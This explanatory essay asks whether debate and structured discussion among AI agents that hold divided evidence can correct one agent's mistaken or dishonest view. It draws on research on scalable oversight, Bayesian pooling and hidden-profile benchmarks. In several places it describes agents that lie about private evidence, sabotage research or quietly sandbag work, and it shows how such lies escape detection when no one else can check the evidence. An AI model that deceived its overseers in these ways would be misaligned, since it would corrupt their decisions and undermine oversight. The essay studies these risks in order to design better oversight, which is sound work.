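# Whether debate among AI agents with divided information corrects one agent's misaligned views

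## What it would mean for a group of AI agents to correct one of them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task on its own by reading files, running commands and deciding what to do next. Developers often put several agents on one job and let them exchange messages. Some researchers see this as a safety measure, because people cannot check everything a capable agent does, but other agents can read its work about as fast as it appears and may catch its errors. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues from the example of human institutions, which separate duties and control who sees what rather than assume that their members are reliable. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three agents that act as a safety net for one another. Its decision rules make at least two of them responsible for every harmful outcome,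 to guard against both a single rogue agent and ordinary error.

Suppose that an online shop stops saving its customers' orders, and three agents look for the cause. One reads the processor's records, one the memory's and one the disk's. The processor agent finds that the load shot up at 14:03 and concludes that too much traffic brought the shop down. The memory agent sees unsaved orders piling up, which would fit an overload. The disk agent finds a log entry from 14:02, when the operating system detected damage in the file system and switched the disk to read-only. The two times make the order of events fairly clear. Orders could no longer be written to the disk, programs kept retrying, and the retries drove up the load. The surge was therefore a symptom of the disk problem, but the processor agent still insists that too much traffic was the cause.

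Real diagnostic systems can look much like this. *Graph of States* (2026), a study of how language models reason from symptoms back to causes, used comparison teams of processor, memory and disk experts, each confined to its own data. One failure in the study was a damaged file system that had become read-only.

The processor agent has a *misaligned view*, meaning a conclusion that an agent holds or promotes and that differs from the truth or from what its overseers want. In the example so far, the agent has made an honest mistake. It read its own records correctly but drew the wrong conclusion because it lacked the disk's log, which held the one fact it needed.

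If the agent instead knows the surge came at 14:03 but reports 14:01, it is lying. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that the other party has not consented to and would not consent to. The other two agents can reason correctly from the false time and still reach the wrong cause, and they can't contradict the report outright because neither can open the processor's records. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5 agents. When one key witness was made to lie, the share of groups whose other members reached a correct majority fell from 72.50% to 14.17%.

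In a third version, all three agents agree that the disk is at fault. The processor agent wants to restart the machine at once, because it puts the shop's opening hours above everything else. The other two want to rescue the unsaved orders first, since a restart would wipe them from memory. Here the agents sincerely disagree about values, and no log entry can settle that. Talking can reveal the disagreement, but then somebody has to decide whose priorities count.

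In practice the kinds overlap. Overseers can still overrule or replace an agent that openly refuses a task, but an agent with the same objection that quietly does the job badly is deceiving them. Anthropic asks Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" and not to pass off deliberately poor work as its best.

### Judged debate

There are two kinds of proposals for using AI agents to correct one another's errors. The older kind goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. In *judged debate*, as researchers now usually run it, two agents argue opposing sides and a separate judge decides between them. The judge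 may be a person or another AI model, often one weaker than the debaters.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge starts out knowing nothing about passports and never sees a full list of considerations, but the exchange leads to the one fact that decides the choice. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter, though they support it with an analogy from complexity theory.

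Debate was proposed from the start as a method of oversight. Researchers call the problem *scalable oversight*, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as the supervision of AI systems more intelligent than humans. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine an agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. They propose to make the agent honest by training it on debates, but they do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument this way. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their proposal addresses the mistaken agent and the lying agent but not the one that wants the shop reopened regardless of the consequences.

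### Group discussion

The other family began as a way to get better answers out of language models. Du, Li and colleagues first circulated the method in 2023 (*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, 2024). Several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a revised answer, and this step repeats for a few rounds. If the copies still disagree, the group's answer is the majority answer. This is *group discussion*, in which agents exchange messages over several rounds and the group's answer comes from their final answers. It has no outside judge and no assigned sides. In these first experiments, nobody had told any agent to lie, and the misaligned views were ordinary errors.

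Both families are called "debate", which causes a lot of confusion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes debate for oversight, where a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers it may be unable to check alone, from debate for answer generation, where the models revise their own output. Later authors have nevertheless applied the cooperative idea to safety. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) treats control as a network's capacity to detect, absorb and correct deviations through internal communication. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed instead of defending fixed positions. Non-expert models that judged the outcome were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Their method keeps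 the judge but has the models cooperate instead of compete, so it combines features of both families.

### The vote that any discussion must beat

*Majority voting* takes much less computation than a discussion. Each agent answers without seeing the others' answers, and the most common answer wins. If three agents each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 78% of the time. So if a group does better than a single agent after a discussion, the discussion may not be what helped.

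Du and colleagues compared discussion with voting using three copies of ChatGPT-3.5. On arithmetic problems, a single copy scored 67.0%, a vote 75.0% and two rounds of discussion 81.8%, so voting alone accounted for more than half of the improvement. Voting did better than discussion in a wider test by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who ran groups of five on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote*. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of discussion 73.8%; with Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. Theory has not settled the matter either. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat voting under certain conditions and the model of Choi and colleagues, in which discussion does not change the average chance of a correct answer.

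Some designers deliberately keep their agents apart. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. Its analyst agents work in separate sessions with different methods, so that one agent's early hypothesis cannot sway the others. The system ranks a cause higher when several of them reach it independently. It put the faulty file among its top three suspects in 10 of 12 past incidents. A single agent did so in 8, at roughly a ninth of the cost. A difference of two incidents out of twelve is thin evidence, but the design makes sense.

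Voting has a serious weakness, though, when only one agent has the decisive fact. In the shop's outage, the processor agent and the memory agent both lean towards an overload, and they would outvote the only agent with the log entry that settles the question. Chu and Shen (2026) give a simpler example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. One agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Alone, each can only put the chance of a match at 50%, and no way of counting or averaging those estimates will show whether the order was right. They can find out by telling each other which connector they know about. In the comparisons by Du and by Choi, every agent had the same question and the same facts, so discussion could help only by improving their reasoning. When agents hold different facts, discussion also lets them share those facts,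 so its poor results against voting don't necessarily apply.

### Correcting the answer, or the agent

Suppose the disk agent persuades the memory agent, and together they outvote the processor agent. The engineers repair the disk and the shop reopens. The group has *corrected the answer* because it reached the right conclusion despite its misaligned member. The processor agent may still believe in the overload and may make the same diagnosis next week. *Correcting the agent* requires the misaligned agent itself to change its view or, through training, its behaviour.

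Agents do sometimes change their views in conversation. Du and colleagues found that their models tended to agree with each other, and that on facts the models were unsure of, they quickly settled on a single version, which was not necessarily correct. Newer models hardly moved when the questions were matters of opinion. In September 2026, Qian had committees of two or three argue over 50 opinion questions, using three GPT-5.6 models together with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members ended on the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, however sharply they disagreed in their replies. Opinion questions have no right answer, so this result doesn't show a failure to correct errors, but it does mean that a transcript full of objections is poor evidence that any agent has reconsidered.

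Even if an agent really changes its mind during a conversation, the underlying model stays the same. This is why Irving and colleagues call alignment "a training-time problem". In their scheme, the judge's verdicts serve as the reward during training, and the trained system can then answer without debating. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate in this way to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies the reward instead of a person.) The paper leaves the effect on scheming and deception to future work. A deceptive agent might also hold back the behaviour that training would reward, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

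Reaching the right answer is enough when the problem is a broken disk, but if the processor agent was lying, the group still has a dishonest agent after it reaches the right answer.

### Divided information is not a knowledge gap

The shop's three agents work with *divided information*, meaning each holds evidence that the others lack. Much of the research on debate instead studies a *knowledge gap*, in which the debaters know more than the judge, whether or not they know the same things as each other.

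The information gap between debaters and judge was originally a stand-in for a gap in ability. Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters more capable than their judge but had no such systems in 2018, so they gave the debaters information that the judge could not see. In their experiment, two programs looked at the same handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit, and the other was assigned to argue for a false one that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. Buhl and colleagues report that the gains from debate have so far appeared where the debaters have more information than the judge, and have not extended to cases where that advantage is small or absent. Yan and colleagues note that most research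 on group discussion gives all agents the same input, and that only recent studies divide the evidence.

The difference matters most when an agent lies. Both debaters saw the whole digit, so the honest one always knew what the liar was leaving out, and neither could fake a pixel. If the processor agent reports a false time, its colleagues have no such protection. Irving and colleagues state that debaters must not be able to lie about the evidence they reveal, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Success in a knowledge-gap experiment is therefore weak evidence that debate would work in the shop, unless another agent or the judge can open the processor's records, or the agents' evidence overlaps enough for a lie to contradict something that someone else saw.

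### What has to go right

After the processor agent reaches its wrong conclusion, a series of conditions must hold for the disk to be repaired. If any one fails, the error can go uncorrected.

First, the disk agent has to mention its log entry, even though the other two already seem to agree. Researchers test this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which the shared evidence favours a wrong option and only the pooled private evidence reveals the right one. The disk agent's message also has to include specific evidence, such as "read-only since 14:02", so that the others can work out the order of events. If it says only "probably the disk", they just have another opinion to weigh against their own. Then the processor agent has to change its view, and the disk agent has to keep its own despite being outnumbered two to one. Chu and Shen similarly distinguish whether agents select the relevant evidence,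 whether the form of the message preserves the information needed for the decision, and whether the recipient uses it correctly.

The agents' errors must also differ. If all three tend to blame traffic whenever load rises, the disk agent may overlook the evidence in its own log. Shared errors are a real concern with copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents set to build a game together each started a branch of the shared code with exactly the same name. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* raises the same concern about supervisors, which can inherit the biases of the agents they watch if they run on the same kind of model.

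Finally, the agents' incentives have to favour telling the truth. A debater whose reward depends on the verdict gains by convincing the judge, which rewards honesty only if the judge can tell honest arguments from merely convincing ones. Irving and colleagues point out that rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest would not fix this, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Human groups have courts that discount the testimony of interested parties, and liars can lose their reputations. Anthropic observes that AI agents do not yet have anything equivalent.

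## What agents must tell each other for pooled evidence to settle a question

Honest agents that all want the right answer can still fail to find it together if their messages omit information needed to reach it. How much they must share depends on how their evidence combines, and sometimes one number from each agent is enough.

### Three sensors

Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and three agents each read a different sensor. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and the sensors' errors are independent. The machine is faulty. Two sensors indicate a fault, but the third indicates none, so the agent reading it puts the chance of a fault at 30%. That agent has a misaligned view, though it reasoned correctly from what it saw.

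Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The misled agent's 30% means odds of 3/7. A sensor reports a fault for 70% of faulty machines and 30% of sound ones, so each report of a fault multiplies the odds by 7/3. When the misled agent hears the other two readings, which both report a fault, its odds rise to 7/3, or 70%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: the agent starts at log-odds of −0.85, adds 0.85 for each of the two readings and ends at +0.85. The other two agents started at 70%, and each hears one reading that supports its own and one that opposes it, so both stay at 70%.

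All three agents now agree on the right answer, and the misled agent has changed its own view. Averaging their first estimates would have given only 57%, because averaging finds a compromise between the estimates instead of combining the readings as separate pieces of evidence. Pooling still fails when most of the readings are wrong, which happens about 22% of the time, as in the earlier vote among three agents. The same arithmetic then leads any agent with a correct reading to the wrong answer. It also assumes that the errors are independent. If the three sensors shared a defect, one mistake would be counted three times.

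So far, a simple vote would work just as well. Now suppose that all three agents have also seen an inspection report, which is right 75% of the time and which found the machine sound. Based on the report alone, the odds of a fault are 1 to 3. All three sensors, however, indicate a fault. Each agent multiplies the odds by 7/3 for its own sensor and gets 7 to 9, a 44% chance of a fault. All three therefore think the machine is probably sound and would vote that way. But the report and the three readings together give odds of about 4.2 to 1, an 81% chance of a fault, which makes this a small example of a hidden profile.

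The agents can get from three estimates of 44% to the correct 81% without describing their sensors, as long as they allow for the report they share. If they just add up their log-odds, they count the report three times and arrive at 32%. They have to subtract the report's log-odds twice, so that it counts once. For *n* agents, the rule is:

pooled log-odds = sum of the agents' log-odds − (*n* − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone

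Chu and Shen call this corrected Bayesian pooling. In their November 2026 experiments, language models read simulated sensors of this kind and output probabilities, which a formula combined. With both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, the corrected rule gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. Chu and Shen scored predictions by *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true outcome shrinks. The corrected rule scored 0.440 and plain averaging 0.514. Adding log-odds without the correction scored 0.560, worse than averaging.

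### How honest agents come to agree

Agents in a conversation have no outside formula, so they must revise their own probabilities as they hear one another's. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must assign the same probability to an event, even if they have quite different evidence, when two conditions hold. They must have a *common prior*, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if neither had any private evidence. Their current probabilities for the event must also be *common knowledge*: both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

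The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. Alice's private evidence divides them into groups, and she must give the event the same probability in every group, say 70%, or her probability would not be common knowledge. The event therefore has a probability of 70% across all the situations together. Bob's evidence divides the same situations differently, but the same reasoning applies, so his probability must also be 70%.

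Two agents can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as Aumann showed with an example of four equally likely cases. The event whose probability Alice and Bob are estimating occurs in cases 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the true case is among the first two or the last two, and Bob can tell only whether it is case 4. If it is case 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob can't exclude case 3, in which Alice would not know his probability. They can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn. When Bob says 1/3, he rules out case 4 for both of them. If Alice then still says 1/2, Bob can rule out case 3, where her probability would have dropped to zero, and he moves to 1/2.

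Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two agents share a prior and have only finitely many possible pieces of evidence. The agents can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents can very probably reach approximate agreement, within ε of each other, by exchanging only on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows.

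Agents can also agree before they have finished learning from each other. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two rational agents each give an estimate of 25% twice, and then both move to 75%. Each repetition lets the listener rule out some evidence that the speaker might have had. An overseer who ended the conversation at the first agreement would have recorded 25%, although the agents were a few messages away from 75%.

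Language models are not ideal reasoners and may not have a common prior, though copies of one model may come close to having one. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other's reasoning is biased.

### Agreement without the answer

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that agents can agree on a probability other than the one their pooled evidence supports. The two connectors from Chu and Shen are a simple example. Both agents say 50% whatever they have seen, so their figures are equal and common knowledge. Neither has any reason to revise, and they could repeat "50%" forever without learning whether the order was right.

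Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus and prove that it cannot happen when the agents' private evidence is independent given the outcome. The sensors meet this condition, because someone who knows that the machine is faulty learns nothing about one sensor from another. The connectors don't, because someone who knows that they match can work out either from the other. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, reach a similar result for evidence that they call *substitutes*, meaning that one piece is worth less to an agent that already has the other. The connectors are *complements*, meaning that each is worthless alone but the two together settle the question. The evidence about the online shop's outage is partly complementary too, since nobody can tell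 which came first from the time of the surge alone or the time of the disk fault alone.

Chu and Shen measure how much agents lose by reporting probabilities instead of facts. Let *Y* be the answer, *S* the evidence that everyone shares, *U* all the private evidence and *P* the exact probabilities that the agents would report. The *reporting loss* is a conditional mutual information:

I(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*) = H(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − H(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

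Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who has the information to the right of the bar. It equals the lowest average log loss achievable with that information. The reporting loss is therefore how much the private facts would further reduce the uncertainty of someone who already had the shared evidence and every agent's probability. It is zero for the sensors. For the connectors, the two reports of 50% leave as much uncertainty as a coin toss and the facts leave none, so the loss is one bit, or 0.693 in the natural-logarithm units that Chu and Shen use. The definition assumes that the agents calculate their probabilities perfectly, so better reasoning can't reduce the loss.

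Such cases are rare in theory. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that, with probability 1, a single exchange of exact probabilities leads two agents to the same conclusion as sharing their evidence. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether they got the same number. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so neither learns anything. But if the dice are slightly uneven, and a six comes up 17.0% of the time while every other number has its own slightly lower chance, then saying "17.0%" reveals a six. The exact probability reveals the evidence behind it. In practice, naming the number rolled is much easier, because exchanging probabilities requires the speaker to calculate to a fraction of a percent and the listener to know which number each probability corresponds to.

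In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) drop the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning. They design procedures in which two parties exchange only predictions, yet do at least as well as the best predictor in a chosen class that can use both parties' data. The guarantee requires that whenever the combined data can beat a constant guess, one party's data can also beat it alone, at least slightly, a condition which the connectors do not meet.

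Verdicts alone convey even less information than probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which the meaning of each clue depends on the clues before it. Alice holds the first and third clues and Bob holds the second. In one case, Alice's first clue puts the chance of "yes" at 70%, and she tells Bob that figure. Bob works out her clue from it, adds his own and says 55%. Alice then works out his clue, adds her other one and reaches 45%, so the better answer is "no". If they exchange only verdicts, both say "yes", and Alice never learns that Bob's clue lowered the chance of "yes". With these numbers, the verdicts they reach contradict the full evidence in a quarter of all cases.

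An overseer therefore can't take agreement as proof that the agents have corrected an error. The agents may have learned everything their messages could convey and still lack the fact that would change their minds.

### Probabilities against facts

Chu and Shen tested whether the reporting loss, a theoretical limit, also occurs in real models. They used the two Qwen models and Google's small Gemma-4-E4B, and told no agent to mislead. One agent saw a customer's order and another saw the product's specifications, including its connector, capacity and operating temperature. Corrected pooling of the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with every model. When a fixed rule passed on the underlying facts instead, a model that read them got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from information missing from those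 probabilities.

The pooled probabilities were right 73% of the time, but always answering "no" would be right about 72% of the time, because only 18 of the 64 possible pairs of order and product are compatible under the task's rules.

In another test, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a sensor reading and half of a code that was useful only when complete. They varied the reporting loss across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the extra log loss from using probabilities instead of facts was always within 0.020 of the predicted value. The smaller model's results were further from the prediction because it made mistakes in estimating probabilities and reading the facts.

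Agents can use each other's facts only if they receive them. When the models themselves chose which facts about the order and the product to send, taking turns under a tight length limit, the larger Qwen model got 53 of 60 right. In all seven errors, a relevant fact had not reached the reader. This was partly due to the experiment's rules, which advised the first speaker to send at most two facts when three mattered. Agents can also fail to volunteer facts that they have room for.

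### Asking first

An agent with a large file can't send everything, and it may not know which part the others need. Chu and Shen modelled this with a repair manual. One agent knew an error code, and the other held a manual of 16 or 64 entries, each saying whether to service the machine. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When a fixed rule selected entries without regard to the code, seven fitted into the message, and they included the right one in only 29 of 100 cases. With some guessing, the reader answered 74 correctly. When the agent with the code spoke first, both Qwen models got all 100 right.

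This advantage came from the length of the messages. When Chu and Shen encoded the manual compactly, all of it fit within the limit, and asking first made no difference on manuals of up to 64 entries. Asking first also works only if the agent includes the error code, which Gemma left out in 32 of 50 exchanges. Gemma got 35 answers right when it asked first, compared with 37 without asking. The reader answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where it received both the code and the entry.

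In an open discussion, an agent's reasons can serve the same purpose as the error code. If the processor agent in the shop says only "overload", the disk agent can't tell which line of its long log bears on that verdict. If the processor agent says "the load shot up at 14:03 and brought the shop down", the disk agent can look for anything that went wrong before 14:03. So agents need to exchange their reasons and facts as well as their verdicts.

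Some evidence for this comes from forecasting. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gave agents partly private sets of evidence and let them exchange the reasoning behind their forecasts. The exchange slightly improved their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.1698 to 0.1647 (lower is better). Dividing the evidence made a larger difference. When all agents had the same evidence, they scored 0.1815 even though they still exchanged their reasoning.

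### Complete messages that agents misread

An agent can receive all the evidence and still fail to answer correctly. Chu and Shen enlarged the manual to 1,024 entries and used the compact code to send all of it, plus the error code, in about 250 tokens. Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, and two of its three failures were confident errors. With eight times as much room for reasoning, the same model got all 25 right from identical messages. Asking first also got all 25 right, with far shorter messages but about eight times the total computation of the original run.

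Larger teams have more trouble. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents that had to work out a joint answer. Even teams of two GPT-OSS-120B agents had success rates 15% to 49% lower than a single agent with all the data. On the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, DeepSeek-V3.1 teams scored 88.0% if near misses counted and 62.0% if they didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents had gathered nearly all the information but failed to combine it. That is plausible, but they infer it from how close the answers were, whereas Chu and Shen checked which facts had reached the reader.

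Shi and colleagues found that longer messages can do harm. In their October 2026 experiments, two agents each saw half of a small maze and had to find the way through together. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano agents almost never succeeded when they passed on their full responses, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the whole map. Pairs did better when they sent only a probability for each possible move, provided that a small program trained on other mazes had first corrected those probabilities for bias. Uncorrected probabilities were mostly no better than naming a single move. Much of the gain for GPT-5.4-nano can be explained by the mazes themselves, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time and a crude rule against the other two moves worked about as well as the trained program. The full responses also did not necessarily include the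 sender's half of the map, so their failure is stronger evidence against passing on unedited reasoning than against sharing facts.

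## Whether agents voice the evidence only they hold

An agent that could settle a question by stating one fact may never state it. Psychologists first found this problem in people. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones. Candidates B and C had four of each. When every student read all of this information, 83% of the groups chose A.

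For other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. In one version, each student also saw all of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. The four students together still had the complete profiles, and the instructions warned them that others might know different things. Yet only 18% of the groups with divided information chose A. In the version that favoured B, discussion increased support for B from 61% of the students to 75%.

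Stasser and Titus give two reasons why evidence held by only one person may go unmentioned. First, a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four people mentions any given fact they know 30% of the time, independently of the others, a fact they all know comes up in 76% of discussions and a fact only one of them knows comes up in 30%. Second, people tend to remember and repeat whatever supports the option they already prefer, which makes private evidence against that option even less likely to come up.

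Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a meta-analysis. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how much of the private information its members pooled, but only at 0.25 with how much they focused their discussion on it. Pooling more of the private information therefore seems to matter more than devoting more of the discussion to it.

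### Four village leaders

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of hidden profiles for language models. In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. All four agents know that West City has hotels with supplies and that East Town offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that the school on North Hill lacks privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails, so North Hill looks like the worst choice.

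Each agent has one more fact:

- The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, which on its own suggests that people can still cross.
- The second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, but not how high the river already is.
- The third knows that the supply truck was heading for the tunnel, which sounds harmless.
- The fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck, but not where the truck is.

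The first two facts together mean that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two show that the fire is at the tunnel. The only safe route left is the driveway to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone. The second agent might worry about the bridge, but would then pick East Town. Even three of the facts are not enough. If the fourth agent doesn't mention the fire, the others can rule out West City but will probably send the village towards the burning tunnel.

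No agent in HiddenBench is told to mislead, so the misaligned views are ordinary mistakes that the shared facts make likely. Unlike the students, the agents are not told that their information may differ, which puts them at a disadvantage.

### How the models did

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and Li and colleagues kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own. They added three tasks of their own and five from experiments on people. The filter used only answers given before any discussion, so it did not favor tasks on which discussion fails.

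Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussing divided evidence, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the evidence. Discussion helped most models, as average accuracy beforehand ranged from 8.2% to 21.7%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, 31 points below its score with all the evidence.

Stronger models were not reliably better at this. The versions of GPT-5 did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, and discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's results. These models date from 2025, but newer ones show the same problem. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that DeepSeek-v4-Pro groups got 43.1% of the HiddenBench tasks right after taking turns to speak, compared with 95.4% for the same model when given all the facts.

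Discussion generally helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four and only 0.6 in groups of seven. However, groups of six gained more than groups of five, and each size above four had only five tasks, all of them new. There is still reason to expect a decline, because each agent holds one private fact and the tasks are designed to require all of them. If each agent mentioned its fact 80% of the time, all the facts would come out in 51% of discussions among three agents but only 21% among seven.

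Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks, including the evacuation, to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted online for 15 minutes. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before the chat to 38.5% after it, while people who had all the facts from the start scored 60.4%. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion and scored 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap between starting accuracy and accuracy with all the facts for people, and about a third for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was more accurate than people when it had all the facts.

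### Do agents fail to tell, or fail to ask?

Li and colleagues conclude that agents reason well from facts once someone discloses them, but do not consider what others might have left unsaid. They tested the first claim by attaching everything each agent knew to its opening message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%.

People seem to need more than full disclosure to find the best option. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants who read a record of a discussion that disclosed all the information still hardly ever found it. The comparison with HiddenBench is not quite fair, because these participants had to weigh up job candidates, whereas the pooled facts in HiddenBench are meant to rule out every option but one.

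The second part of the diagnosis has weaker support. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that others knew different things raised accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, about a quarter of the way to the score with all the facts. If the agents had simply not realised this, telling them should have solved most of the problem. Instructing them to share all information raised accuracy to 46.7%. The standard prompt also told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for evidence after an agent has stated its opinion.

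Another test suggests that Gemini-2.5-Flash fails for a different reason. Li and colleagues added a "secretary", an agent that summarised in each round what the others had disclosed so far. GPT-4.1 improved only to 24.1%, as expected if its agents had never mentioned the decisive facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved to 71.3%. Since the secretary could only summarise facts already disclosed, Gemini's agents must have mentioned many of them, then presumably lost track of them or given them too little weight.

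Longer discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and fell back to 13.3% with 20. Instructing one agent in four to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An overseer therefore can't count on a devil's advocate to bring out missing evidence.

### Getting the facts out

Li and colleagues then tried a short protocol that begins with two rounds of exchange. In each round, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol does not warn agents that information is divided or require them to disclose everything.

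Suppose East Town is the leading choice in the evacuation. The fourth agent has to find something wrong with East Town, and the fire is the most worrying thing it knows. Once it mentions that the fire has blocked the supply truck, the third agent has a reason to say that the truck was heading for the tunnel. In an ordinary discussion, either agent could have agreed that the volunteers sounded helpful without sharing what it knew.

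The table compares the protocol with the other methods on the same 18 tasks.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | not reported |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | not reported |

These gains are very large, but they probably overstate what to expect elsewhere. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion and Flash-Lite 39.4%, so their starting scores on these 18 tasks were unusually low. The early favourite in a hidden profile is also always wrong, so asking for objections to it is bound to help. Doing the same when the first impression is correct might do harm.

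The protocol requires each agent to volunteer facts and objections, but it never has one agent ask another what it knows. GPT-4.1 still reached 80% with it, which suggests that its main problem was agents not sharing what they knew.

The order of a conversation matters for people as well. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which groups that had to exchange facts before stating preferences solved the hidden profile 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that stated their preferences first.

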